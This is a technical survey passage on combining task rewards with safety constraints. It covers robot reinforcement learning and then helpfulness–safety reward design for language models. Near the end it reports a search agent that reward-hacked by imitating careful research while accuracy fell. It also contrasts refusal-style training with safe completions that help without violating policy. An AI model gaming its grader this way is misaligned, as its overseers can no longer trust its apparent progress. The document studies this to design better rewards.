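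This is good evidence that a designer can specify several behaviours without searching for weights. It is weaker evidence that the constrained method learns better than penalties do, because the five-requirement agents trained for 10 million steps, while the agents in the penalty search trained for 3 million and didn't have the extra incentive to reach the goal.

### When the average hides rare disasters

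Suppose one robot has a cost of 20 in every episode, and another has a cost of 0 in 98 episodes out of 100 and 1,000 in the other two. Both average 20, so both meet a limit of 25 on the expected cost.

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) divides each recent episode's cost by the cost limit, counts anything over the limit as 1, and compares the resulting distribution with one the designer considers safe. It uses the difference to calculate an upper bound on the risk of high costs. If the bound is low enough, the next update raises the return; otherwise, it only reduces cost.

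They tested it on Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated tasks with costs. In the Goal tasks, a point-shaped robot or a car visits a series of targets while avoiding hazards. In the Circle tasks, it follows a circular path without leaving a safe zone. The cost limit was 25 per episode. Each cell below gives the share of episodes within the limit during the last fifth of training, followed by the average return of those episodes.

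| Method | PointGoal | CarGoal | PointCircle | CarCircle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO (limits expected cost) | 26%, 19.2 | 26%, 22.9 | 78%, 47.2 | 58%, 18.2 |
| EVO (models extreme costs) | 99%, 3.7 | 100%, 3.2 | 99%, 44.3 | 100%, 15.6 |
| Saute (adds remaining budget to the state) | 56%, 14.3 | 58%, 17.5 | 99%, 41.3 | 100%, 14.3 |
| Simmer (Saute with a changing budget) | 86%, 12.3 | 70%, 15.6 | 92%, 40.8 | 98%, 14.5 |
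| SteinGate | 99%, 9.8 | 100%, 12.7 | 99%, 46.2 | 100%, 16.8 |

The percentages are a somewhat unfair measure of CPO, which is designed to keep the average cost at the limit. Even if it did this perfectly, roughly half of its episodes could be above 25. But its average cost was also often too high, so the choice of measure explains only part of its poor result.

On the Circle tasks, SteinGate earns a higher return than Saute and Simmer and is at least as safe, apart from a negligible difference on CarCircle. On the Goal tasks, greater safety comes with lower return. Saute and Simmer both earn more than SteinGate in the episodes that count in PointGoal and CarGoal, although Chemingui and colleagues write that SteinGate consistently beats them on return. Which method is best on these tasks depends on how bad a violation is. If an episode over the limit is worth nothing, Simmer is slightly ahead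 in PointGoal, at 10.6 against 9.6, and SteinGate leads in CarGoal. If a violation does real damage, SteinGate leads in both.

Two standard Lagrangian methods stayed above the cost limit for long periods in the same study. Chemingui and colleagues ran them with a software library's default settings, so the result is stronger evidence against untuned multipliers than against Lagrangian methods in general. They also tested simulated walkers with speed limits, including Ant and a humanoid. CPO's costs swung widely on Ant and HalfCheetah, while SteinGate quickly settled within the limit.

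SteinGate is better suited to frequent violations than to rare ones. In the Goal tasks, it evaluated each policy on 16 episodes, and a disaster that happens once in 1,000 episodes would be missing from 98% of such samples. The method also counts every cost over the limit as 1, so it does not distinguish a cost of 26 from a cost of 2,600.

### A penalty for needing the safety filter

Penalties and hard safeguards can work together. In *Platform-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safe Exploration of Cluttered Environments*, Calzolari, Sumathy and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to map a 50-by-50-cell area with 45 round obstacles. A safety filter checked every move and replaced any impossible one with the closest possible alternative, so the robot could not collide with an obstacle.

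They compared four rewards:

- 100 points for mapping 98% of the area, and nothing before that.
- The same, plus a point for each newly mapped cell.
- The same, minus half a point for a step that reveals nothing.
- The same, except that a step that reveals nothing is scored by whether it brings the robot closer to promising unexplored areas.

Calzolari and colleagues tested each reward with and without a penalty of −1 whenever the filter intervened, for a total of eight variants. They ran each trained policy in 100 random environments.

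The penalized policies generally needed the filter less often. The best variant combined the penalty with the fourth reward and had typically mapped over 99% of the area after 1,000 steps. The worst, with only the final 100 points and no penalty, had mapped 6.7%. With the penalty added to that reward, some robots mapped far more than others. One likely reason for the improvement is that the penalty teaches a robot not to keep pushing against obstacles, even if it almost never earns the final reward.

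The penalty replaces the rest of the step's reward, so the robot receives that reward only if the filter did not have to correct its move. A move that reveals ten new cells earns 10 if the robot chose a possible move and −1 if the filter had to correct it. In this case, a correction lowers the reward by 11, although the penalty's weight is only −1.

The 100 simulations measure how each policy performs on different maps. They do not show how much the results would vary if a new policy were trained with the same reward, and the study appears to include only one trained policy per variant. The large differences between rewards are probably real, but the smaller ones may not be.

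### When a simple penalty is enough

To use a fixed penalty, the designer subtracts one number from the reward and runs a standard algorithm, without a separate estimate of long-run cost, a multiplier or a step size for it. The reward function also stays the same throughout training, which avoids the oscillation that adjusting a multiplier can cause.

A penalty suits a requirement that is a preference with a known monetary value. If a robot's electricity and its deliveries can both be valued in money, the designer can calculate λ, and a limit on energy use would only hinder the robot. Penalties also work when the requirement barely conflicts with the goal. In Roy's search, all seven weights produced agents that looked at the marker often enough. When a filter already prevents collisions, as in the mapping study, a poorly chosen weight reduces efficiency but not safety.

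An intermediate option is to penalize the agent only for the part of its average cost that exceeds the limit. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) uses such a penalty because it is simpler to implement than a Lagrangian method, and reports that it works well in practice. For the robot with a fast and a slow policy, any weight above 1.5 on the excess makes the even mix the best choice, because running fast more often adds more penalty than reward, and running fast less often gives up reward without reducing the penalty.

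If the designer squares the excess, a small violation adds almost no penalty, and the same robot settles at 0.75/λ above the limit. With λ = 10, its average cost is 2.075. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties like this one typically match the limit exactly only as the weight goes to infinity, and that large weights make training noisier and the agent overcautious. Either version also requires an estimate of the average cost, so the designer loses some of the simplicity that made a penalty attractive.

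## Ending the episode on failure

With a penalty or a cost limit, the designer has to choose a number for how bad a violation is or how much violation is acceptable. Ending the episode when the agent fails seems to avoid this choice. The agent earns nothing after termination, so a robot that falls loses the reward it would have earned by staying up.

The return a robot loses when a fall ends the episode depends on every other term in the reward. With γ = 0.99, a robot that would have earned 0.8 on every later step loses 80 by falling, and one that would have earned 0.1 loses 10. If the later rewards would have been negative, falling increases the robot's return.

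### When falling is the better choice

In an invented example, a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal 100 steps away, and a fall ends the episode with a penalty of 10. The discounted penalties for walking to the goal add up to 1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹⁹, or about 63. The robot loses only 10 by falling at once, so the best policy is to fall. Walking would be better only if the goal were at most 10 steps away or carried a reward of more than about 145. A penalty of 1 per step worked well in the 60-square corridor because the agent could end that episode only by reaching the far end.

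In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a general result for an ideal agent that knows its environment. Termination is equivalent to entering a state that gives zero reward forever. If all rewards are non-negative and some action has a positive value, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain termination. If all rewards are negative, it chooses such an action whenever one is available. Subtracting 1 from rewards between 0 and 1 is therefore enough to make a self-preserving agent seek termination. In episodes of fixed length, the same subtraction would not change which policy is best, because every policy would lose the same amount.

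Engineers usually prevent this with a survival bonus, like the one in ManiSkill's humanoid walking task. *HuMBLE* (2026) uses one to keep a humanoid robot's total reward positive. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated two-legged walker and scored the trained agents without the bonus. A bonus of 1 clearly gave the best results. With no bonus, the agent had trouble discovering how to walk, and with a bonus of 5, it collected the bonus and neglected the other reward terms.

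If every reward lies between 0 and 1, surviving longer never lowers the return, but unsafe behavior that ends the episode early may still give a higher return than safe behavior. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that sprints for 30 steps at a reward of 1 per step and then falls has a return of about 26. A robot that moves slowly and safely at a reward of 0.2 per step has a return of at most 20, even if it never falls.

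Positive rewards also cause trouble when success ends the episode, because the agent may hover near the goal to keep collecting them. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) describes a similar problem in imitation learning, where the program learns its reward from an expert's demonstrations. When the learned reward was always positive, the agent could go on collecting it without attempting the task. An always-negative reward creates the opposite bias, towards ending the episode early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that such a reward fails when an episode can end in several ways, because the agent may end it the quickest way instead of completing the task.

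### How large the final penalty has to be

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) works out how large a penalty guarantees that the best policy is safe. It treats an unsafe state as one the agent never leaves, with a reward of −C on every step. It assumes that an unsafe action leads to such a state within H steps and that a safe action leaves the agent able to stay safe forever. The worst safe future then earns the lowest reward, r_min, on every step. The best unsafe future earns the highest, r_max, for H steps and −C from then on. Comparing the two gives the condition

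C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With γ = 0.99, H = 10 and rewards between −1 and 0, C has to exceed 1.11 per step, equivalent to a single penalty of about 111. With rewards between 0 and 1, a single penalty of about 11 is enough. The argument applies only to deterministic environments, because if every action carries some risk of a fall, no action is safe in this sense.

*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result for cost limits, also assuming no randomness. If the program ends the episode as soon as the agent exceeds the cost limit, and the reward on termination is low enough, the best policy is also the best one that stays within the limit.

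Termination also changes what the agent practises. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained animated characters to copy human movements, points out that without termination, most early training data would show a character struggling on the ground. But an agent whose episodes always end at the first violation sees only a small part of the environment. Sun and colleagues identify this as the main difficulty with their method.

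### Turning a violation into a probability

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, introduced a gentler version called Constraints as Terminations, in which a small violation removes only a fraction of the future reward. For each constraint, the program measures by how much the robot exceeds the limit. It then computes a termination probability

δ = largest value, over all constraints, of p × (excess/largest recent excess)

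The ratio is capped at 1, so p is the highest probability of ending the episode that the constraint can produce. The largest recent excess is a moving average of the worst violation in each batch of training data.

The robot, a light four-legged machine called Solo-12, has a torque limit of 3 newton metres per joint. Suppose the torque at one knee reaches 3.6 newton metres, an excess of 0.6. If the largest recent excess is 1.2 and p is 0.25, the ratio is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5, so δ = 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

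The simulated robot keeps moving after a violation, so it can learn how to recover. The learning algorithm multiplies the reward for the step where the violation occurs, and for all later steps, by 1 − δ = 0.875. Ten violations in a row leave about 26% of the later reward. An engineer only has to scale the rewards and replace the usual "episode over" flag, which is 0 or 1, with δ. Lagrangian methods need a multiplier and usually a separate cost estimate for each constraint.

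Dividing by the largest recent excess puts torques, speeds and forces on the same scale. As training reduces the worst violations, this divisor shrinks, so the same excess is penalized more heavily.

Only the constraint that gives the largest δ counts. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) applies the method to capturing tumbling objects. It explains that this rule prevents simultaneous violations from adding up to an overwhelming signal and lets engineers add constraints without retuning the others. Solo-12 has more than 60 constraint terms. If 60 violations each removed 5% of the future reward independently, only 4.6% would remain, whereas 95% remains under the maximum rule. However, while one violation is severe, the robot gains nothing by reducing the milder ones.

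### Why some violations remain

Chane-Sane and colleagues set p = 1 for hard constraints, such as avoiding knee or body collisions. For soft constraints, p rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robot can explore freely at first.

A soft constraint imposes a limited penalty for a violation, so the robot will violate the constraint if doing so earns enough reward to outweigh the penalty. The table shows how much of its return a robot keeps if it earns a constant reward and violates a constraint on every step, with γ = 0.99.

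| δ on every step | Share of the return kept |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 3% |

A constant violation with δ = 0.001 therefore increases the expected return if it raises the per-step reward by more than about 10%. For δ = 0.01, the violation would have to double the reward. Robots trained this way tend to eliminate large violations but keep small ones that increase the return.

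Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues, who used the method for their lunar robot, accordingly describe soft constraints as strong preferences rather than guarantees. Their claim that a hard constraint leaves no room for a trade-off with the task is too strong, because δ = 1 removes only the reward from the violation onwards. The robot that sprints for 30 steps keeps its 26 points and still scores higher than the careful one.

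### Tests on a walking robot

Chane-Sane and colleagues first compared methods on flat ground in simulation, with four training runs each. Their method averaged a reward of 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. A penalty-based method for constrained learning averaged 593 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time.

Two stricter versions earned no reward. One set p = 1 for every constraint, and the other cut off all reward at any violation. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that an untrained robot always violates some constraint, so it never receives a reward to learn from. The result is good evidence for graded termination when there are dozens of constraints. It is weaker evidence against Sun and colleagues' algorithm, because the comparison left out a component that helps the policy cope with having seen few states.

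The real robot then had to cross stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. The table gives averages over all obstacles, with ten attempts per obstacle for each of four trained policies.

| Version | Success | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Following the commanded speed is a reward | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Following the commanded speed is a constraint | 90.6% | 1.7% |
| Rules on walking style also apply on obstacles | 34.4% | 3.7% |

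Most of the gap between the first two versions comes from climbing the stairs sideways, which the first robot often did not attempt. The third version did badly because some of its constraints conflicted with the task. For example, a robot cannot keep its body level while climbing a platform. Constraints save the designer from tuning weights, but a badly chosen one can still prevent the robot from doing the task.

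### When the reward is negative

The factor 1 − δ discourages violations only if the reward it multiplies is positive. If a step's total reward is −1, a violation with δ = 0.5 raises it to −0.5 and halves every later negative reward. A robot that expects −1 on all future steps improves its return from −100 to −50 with a single violation.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues analysed this problem in October 2026 and wrote that the original method had not addressed it. Parts of the problem were already known. Chane-Sane and colleagues had assumed non-negative rewards, and *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) had warned that combining ordinary termination with negative rewards can make ending early look like a good solution. The 2026 study adds the rule that every reward term should be bounded and non-negative.

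The robot's secondary terms follow this rule. P is power in watts, a is the change in a joint's command since the last step, and Φ is an average stability angle between −90° and 90°.

| Term | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Low leg power | exp(−P/450) | 0.5 |
| Low arm power | exp(−P/20) | 0.2 |
| Smooth leg commands | average of exp(−a/0.25) over the joints | 0.2 |
| Smooth arm commands | average of exp(−a/0.25) over the joints | 0.25 |
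| Stability | (Φ + 90°)/180° | 0.4 |

The rule is stricter than necessary, because scaling by 1 − δ cannot raise the return as long as the total reward is never negative, even if some terms are. But the rule is easier to check. A designer can check the sign of each term separately, whereas checking the total requires knowing how large all the terms can be in every state.

Like other bounded scores, the ones in the table barely distinguish bad behaviour from very bad. The arm's power score is already below 0.01 at 100 watts, so using 200 watts barely lowers it further. For the legs, constraints on torque and speed set limits where the scores no longer make much difference. The arm has no constraints in training, and Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues rely on its low-level controller to enforce its limits.

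A designer could instead keep the penalties and add a constant that makes the total positive. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) also scale current and future rewards by a continuation probability, which corresponds to 1 − δ. They showed that adding a constant κ to every reward then raises the objective by κ times the probability of survival, averaged over a random time horizon. The constant has the same role as a Lagrange multiplier on a survival constraint, so it sets how much the agent will give up to stay safe. A reward of 1 − effort already includes such an incentive, because the agent receives the 1 only while it survives.

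A simulated humanoid with 90 muscles, trained with that reward, matched human walking data for 62.9% of the gait cycle, compared with 64.6% for an established method. However, it reached its best result after 21 million training steps instead of 90 million. Each method was run only three times. In a car task with a limit on total cost, one of the paper's two algorithms, run with a fixed penalty strength, either exceeded the limit or lost most of its reward. Survival weighting suits limits that apply at each moment better than limits on a total.

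### Positive reward times the exponential of the penalties

Designers of walking robots had already found another way to keep the reward positive. Ji, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator*, trained a small four-legged robot that ran at up to 3.75 m/s on normal ground. They added up the positive terms and the penalties separately and combined them as

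reward = positive sum × exp(0.2 × penalty sum)

The penalty sum is negative, so the exponential lies between 0 and 1. If the positive terms add up to 3 and the penalties to −5, an ordinary sum gives −2, while this formula gives 3 × e⁻¹, or 1.1. Ji and colleagues chose it to keep the reward positive and discourage the robot from ending the episode early.

Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, used the same form with 0.02 in place of 0.2. They were concerned that large penalties could outweigh the task reward, and that the robot might then abandon the task or end the episode. In their version, better progress on the task raises the reward however large the penalties are.

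Because the reward is a product, the same improvement raises it more for a robot that already does well. Reducing the penalties by 1 raises the reward by about 22%, or by about 2% with the 0.02 setting.

Ji and colleagues also give a reward of −10 when the robot's body touches something and the episode ends. If a trained robot earned 3 per step with γ = 0.99, the lost future reward would be worth about 300, and the penalty of 10 would add little. For an untrained robot that earns 0.01 per step, the lost reward is worth 1, so the penalty provides most of the deterrent.

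### The lunar robot's results

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues tested Constraints as Terminations on a task where failure is much more serious. They simulated a commercially available robot under one-sixth of Earth's gravity on rough ground, hills and craters. Each episode lasted 10 seconds, with targets up to about 2.5 m away. Training used 4,096 simulated robots in parallel and took about 12 hours on one graphics card.

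The hard constraints forbid contact by any body part except the feet, a tilt of more than 90° and foot impacts above 150 newtons. The soft constraints limit joint torque, joint speed, body speed, leg posture, stumbling and slipping. The maximum termination probability for the soft constraints rises from 5% to 25% over the first 60% of training.

The stability term accounts for the robot's own acceleration. A sideways acceleration of 0.5 m/s² tilts the combined force on the robot about 3° from vertical on Earth but 17° on the Moon, where a robot whose centre of mass is above its feet can still tip over. The program draws a pyramid from the centre of mass to the feet on the ground and measures the angle by which the combined force lies inside each face. It averages these angles to get Φ and converts Φ to a score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means an average margin of zero. If fewer than three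 feet touch the ground, the score is 0.

The usual stability measure is the smallest angle, since a robot tips over its weakest side. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues use the average because the smallest angle jumps from one face to another whenever a foot lands or lifts, and using it would reward improvement on only one side at a time. The average gives a smoother signal, but it can be high when three sides have a good margin and the fourth has a poor one.

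On the easiest terrain, 5,000 simulated robots had an average error of 3.22 cm in position and 6.83° in orientation. The ground in these tests was softer than in training. The position error rose to about 7 cm on the steepest hills and 13 cm in craters with 30° slopes. Soil density made little difference, except that loose soil on steep hills added about 2 cm.

To test the constraints, they trained another policy without the soft ones. The table shows the share of time each policy spent over each limit on easy, rough ground.

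| Soft constraint | All constraints | Hard constraints only |
|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.92% |
| Hip torque | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| Joint speed | 0% | 4.89% |
| Body speed | 11.58% | 22.66% |
| Leg posture | 6.45% | 38.60% |
| Stumbling | 0% | 3.42% |
| Slipping | 2.52% | 4.27% |

In the table, violations of the knee torque limit fell by a factor of more than 2,000, while those of the body speed and slipping limits only about halved, but Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues summarize the results as a reduction of up to an order of magnitude.

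They attribute the remaining speeding to a conflict in the task, since a robot moving at the limit of 0.25 m/s covers exactly 2.5 m in 10 seconds. But the robot doesn't have to travel the whole distance, because its arm can reach the last part. It also receives more reward the sooner it arrives, so it probably has a reason to speed even when the target is closer than 2.5 m.

Removing one constraint at a time shows that the constraints work largely independently. Without the posture limit, the share of time spent violating it rose from 6.45% to 52.91%, and most other figures barely changed. Without the speed limit, speeding rose from 11.58% to 21.79%.

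The policy with all constraints never violated a hard one in 5,000 episodes, which is statistically compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 6 in 10,000 episodes on that terrain. The experiment included no policy trained without the hard constraints, so it does not show how much they contributed. The figures measure how long the robot exceeded a limit but not by how much, and all the tests took place in simulation.

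The experiments support the claim that the soft constraints change how the robot moves. The argument for non-negative terms is only mathematical, because no policy was trained with ordinary penalties for comparison. The stability term was not tested separately. A preliminary version of the study, *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), had larger errors, but its reward, constraints and terrain were all different, so the comparison doesn't show which change reduced the errors. Training the same robot with penalties for power and jerky movement would show whether the sign problem matters in practice when the main task reward is large and positive.

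## Helpfulness and safety in language model training

A language model usually receives one reward for a whole answer, while a walking robot receives a reward many times a second. The language model's reward comes from a grader, which may be a program that checks the result or a reward model, a neural network trained to score answers. If the grader scores the answer as a whole, a harmless first paragraph can't make up for a dangerous second one, whereas good steps can make up for a bad one in a robot's return. The designer still has to combine helpfulness and safety into one number.

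### Grading the answer instead of the request

OpenAI used to train its chat models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply fully or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how this can fail. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, for the electrical details of setting off a firework composition from a distance. o3 answered in full when they phrased the question as an engineering calculation but refused when they phrased it more bluntly, although both versions asked for the same information.

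Their replacement, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, is called safe-completion training. One reward model gives the answer a safety score s, which is 1 for full compliance with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and something in between for borderline cases. Another gives a helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1. The reward is

reward = h × s

A bare "I can't help with that" is safe but doesn't help the user. If h measured only whether users got what they asked for, this refusal would earn 0, the same as a dangerous answer, so training would not favor the refusal over the dangerous answer. Yuan and colleagues therefore also count indirect help, such as explaining the refusal clearly or suggesting a safe alternative. The score h is high if the answer does well on either kind.

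### Four answers to the same question

The table compares the product with a weighted sum, 0.6h + 0.4s, for four invented answers to a risky question.

| Answer | h | s | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and unsafe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with a brief explanation | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Safe partial help | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

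Both rules give the highest reward to safe partial help. They rank the other answers differently, which matters when no such answer exists or the model hasn't found one yet. If the model can only refuse or comply fully, the sum gives the unsafe answer a higher reward than the refusal, and the product does the reverse.

The sum misranks the answers because of its weights. With equal weights, it would rank the four answers in the same order as the product. If helpfulness has any weight below 50%, every fully safe answer scores higher than every fully unsafe one, so a designer can rule out the worst answers without multiplying the scores.

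The product also penalizes mild violations only lightly. An answer with h = 1 and s = 0.75 earns 0.75, which beats the fully safe answer's 0.70. A sum with 40% of the weight on helpfulness reverses this ranking, giving the violating answer 0.85 and the safe one 0.88. Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as "strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints", but their formula lets the model trade a little safety for enough helpfulness. How often this happens depends on how the grader assigns intermediate scores. Squaring s would reduce the violating answer's reward to 0.56, and a cost limit would remove the trade-off from the reward.

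Suppose the safety grader gives s = 1 instead of 0 to one in four complete but unsafe answers. These answers then receive an average reward of 0.25, which is more than the 0.20 for a refusal but much less than the 0.70 for safe partial help. Rewarding safe partial help therefore makes training less sensitive to grading errors, provided the model learns to give that help.

### What OpenAI's comparisons found

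Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers per prompt from each model. A separate model judged whether each answer was safe and, if so, rated its helpfulness from 1 to 4.

A controlled experiment compared two models that were meant to differ only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about as safe as the other model on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Its safe answers scored slightly higher for helpfulness on benign and dual-use prompts, and more than one point higher on malicious ones. The helpfulness scale gives 1 to a bare refusal, 2 to safety advice and 3 to concrete alternatives. The gain on malicious prompts is less impressive than it sounds because the scale credits the same indirect help that the reward encouraged.

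In another comparison, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones, but the two models differ in much more than their safety training.

Human reviewers provide a more independent check, because they didn't see OpenAI's policy. Three to five of them compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| | Refusal training | Safe-completion training | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
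|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful than its rival | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also milder. In the controlled experiment, reviewers rated a third fewer answers as clearly unsafe. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

A graded safety score should have this effect, because replacing a severe violation with a mild one raises the reward. But it also gives the model less incentive to remove the mild violation. On malicious requests for illicit help, the controlled safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the comparison model, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor. Soft constraints gave the walking robots a similar incentive to keep small violations.

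The results support the method as a whole, but they do not show how much of the improvement came from multiplying h and s. Before reinforcement learning, the safe-completion model learned from examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, limited high-level guidance, or a refusal with alternatives. The refusal-trained model had learned only to comply or refuse. OpenAI also revised its policy on illicit behaviour, so that answers were judged by whether they would meaningfully help someone do harm, and the reward included indirect help. Yuan and colleagues did not report a version that kept these changes but added h and s instead of multiplying them.

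### Training agents on the average of both scores

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four small open models on an average of safety and helpfulness scores. The models used simulated tools to carry out tasks such as freeing disk space without deleting important files. Evaluators scored each attempt from 0 to 3 on safety and on helpfulness. Direct preference optimization trained the models on pairs of attempts, making the better attempt in each pair more likely.

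Models trained on the average of the helpfulness and safety scores fell on the same trade-off line as models trained on either score alone, so safer models were less helpful. Yet the data included attempts that did well on both. For example, an agent could gather information with its tools and then offer the user clear options before doing anything risky.

This result could come from how Plaut selected the pairs rather than from averaging itself. He kept only pairs whose averages differed by at least 2. An attempt that scores 3 on both safety and helpfulness averages 3, while one that scores 3 on safety and 0 on helpfulness averages 1.5. That gap is only 1.5, so the selection dropped the kind of comparison that would train a model to be both safe and helpful. Multiplying the scores instead would give these two attempts 9 and 0.

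Plaut also trained models on safety first and then on helpfulness. The models kept 84% of the safety gain. He had not expected this, because earlier studies of chat models had found safety training easy to undo. A designer might therefore train on the two scores in sequence, although this didn't produce agents that did well on both either.

### Combining learned reward models

Multiplying requires scores with a meaningful zero, and many reward models don't have one. They learn from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, is

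probability that A is preferred to B = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The predicted preferences depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves them unchanged. But if that score is multiplied by another, adding 100 can change which answer has the highest product.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, solve this by choosing a reference answer that counts as good enough. The probability p = σ(r − r_ref) that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference lies between 0 and 1. They use its logarithm as the reward, and for two properties they add the logarithms:

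reward = log p_helpful + log p_harmless

Like the product of scores, this rule works as a soft "and", because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. If people's judgements of the two properties are independent for a given answer, p_helpful × p_harmless is the probability that the answer is both helpful and harmless.

The logarithm suits the usual training objective for language models, which combines the reward with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With a penalty weight of γ, the best policy's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability times e^(reward/γ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. With the logarithmic reward and γ = 1, the multiplier is p_helpful × p_harmless.

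In an example from Wang and colleagues, a balanced answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each property, while a lopsided one has chances of 45% and 99%. Measured from the reference, the raw scores add up to about 4.39 for both answers, so training on the sum favours neither. The products of the chances are 0.81 and about 0.45, so the new rule favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8.

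The transformation also limits the reward for improving an answer that is already good. If one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%, training on raw scores multiplies the likelihood of the second relative to the first by about 10. With the logarithm, the factor is 1.01. A reward model is unlikely to tell such answers apart reliably, so training on the difference may teach the language model tricks instead of better answers. In the experiments, models trained on raw scores wrote lists or told users to consult a professional more often than models trained on transformed scores.

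Adding logarithms also avoids the weak signal that a plain product gives when two factors are near zero. Doubling one probability adds 0.69 to the sum of logarithms, whatever the other probability is. But the logarithm has no lower limit, so one very low score can outweigh everything else, as it can with an unbounded penalty.

To test the rule, Wang and colleagues trained a small Google model to be helpful and harmless. An answer counted as a success if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both properties. The rule beat the best weighted sum of raw scores they found after trying helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.9.

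They also ran a test without training, in which they drew up to 191 answers from the starting model and picked the one with the highest combined score. The new rule again performed best. Because only the scoring differed, this test is cleaner evidence about combination rules than OpenAI's comparison. However, the measure of success favours a rule that acts as an "and", and a designer who would accept a small loss in harmlessness for a large gain in helpfulness might judge the results differently.

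The choice of reference answer sets the balance between the two properties, as a weight would. If the reference for one property has a low score, answers soon reach the flat part of that property's curve, and training concentrates on the other property. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues estimated a separate reference for each prompt from samples of the starting model's answers. In a test on helpfulness alone, using the same fixed reference for all prompts did worse than leaving the scores untransformed.

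### Rewarding good behaviour only when the answer is right

Rewards for agents that use tools often include several terms for behaviour, and these can outweigh the goal. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a language model that learned to answer questions by running searches. Its reward was a weighted sum of five terms. One was F1, which scores from 0 to 1 how well the words of the answer match those of the correct answer. Another rewarded answers that drew on the retrieved text, and the other three penalised excessive searching, repeated queries and malformed commands.

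At step 500 of training, about 26.8% of the agent's answers on held-out questions matched the correct answer exactly. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. The agent made about one query per question, and its grounding score, which measures use of the retrieved text, was around 88%. It had learned to imitate careful research, which was easier than finding the right answer. Training later collapsed, and collapsed again after Verma doubled the maximum output length.

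He then made the behaviour terms depend on correctness:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (behaviour terms)

The factor F1 × σ(F1) is a correctness gate. It is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma reports that the hacking stopped, because a completely wrong answer no longer received any reward for good behaviour.

The gate opens gradually. As F1 goes from 0 to 1, σ(F1) rises only from 0.5 to 0.73, so the formula is not very different from multiplying the behaviour terms by F1. Verma prefers this to an on-off gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but that is a weak reason, since algorithms of this kind do not differentiate the reward. His stronger reason is that a nearly correct answer that uses its sources gets a slightly higher reward than a nearly correct guess.

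The gate also removes the penalties when the answer is wrong, so an agent that sends 20 redundant searches is penalized for them only if it gets the answer right. Correct answers still earn more as long as the penalties are small compared with F1. But if a search could do damage, for example by running up a large bill, the designer would have to apply its penalty to wrong answers too.

An agent learns little if the gate almost never opens. GRPO, the training algorithm from the train-delay study, compares each answer with others to the same question, so the agent learns nothing from a group in which every answer earns 0. Suppose a model answers correctly 1% of the time and writes 16 answers to each question. About 85% of the groups then contain no correct answer (0.99¹⁶). With an on-off gate, the behaviour terms have no effect in those groups, even if the model searched sensibly for some answers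 and did not search at all for others.

Partial credit such as F1 helps by raising the gate above 0 for partly right answers. Showing the model examples beforehand can also help. In safe-completion training, every answer in a group would also earn 0 if the group contained only dangerous answers and useless refusals. OpenAI's initial training on good examples makes such groups less likely.

### Normalizing each reward separately

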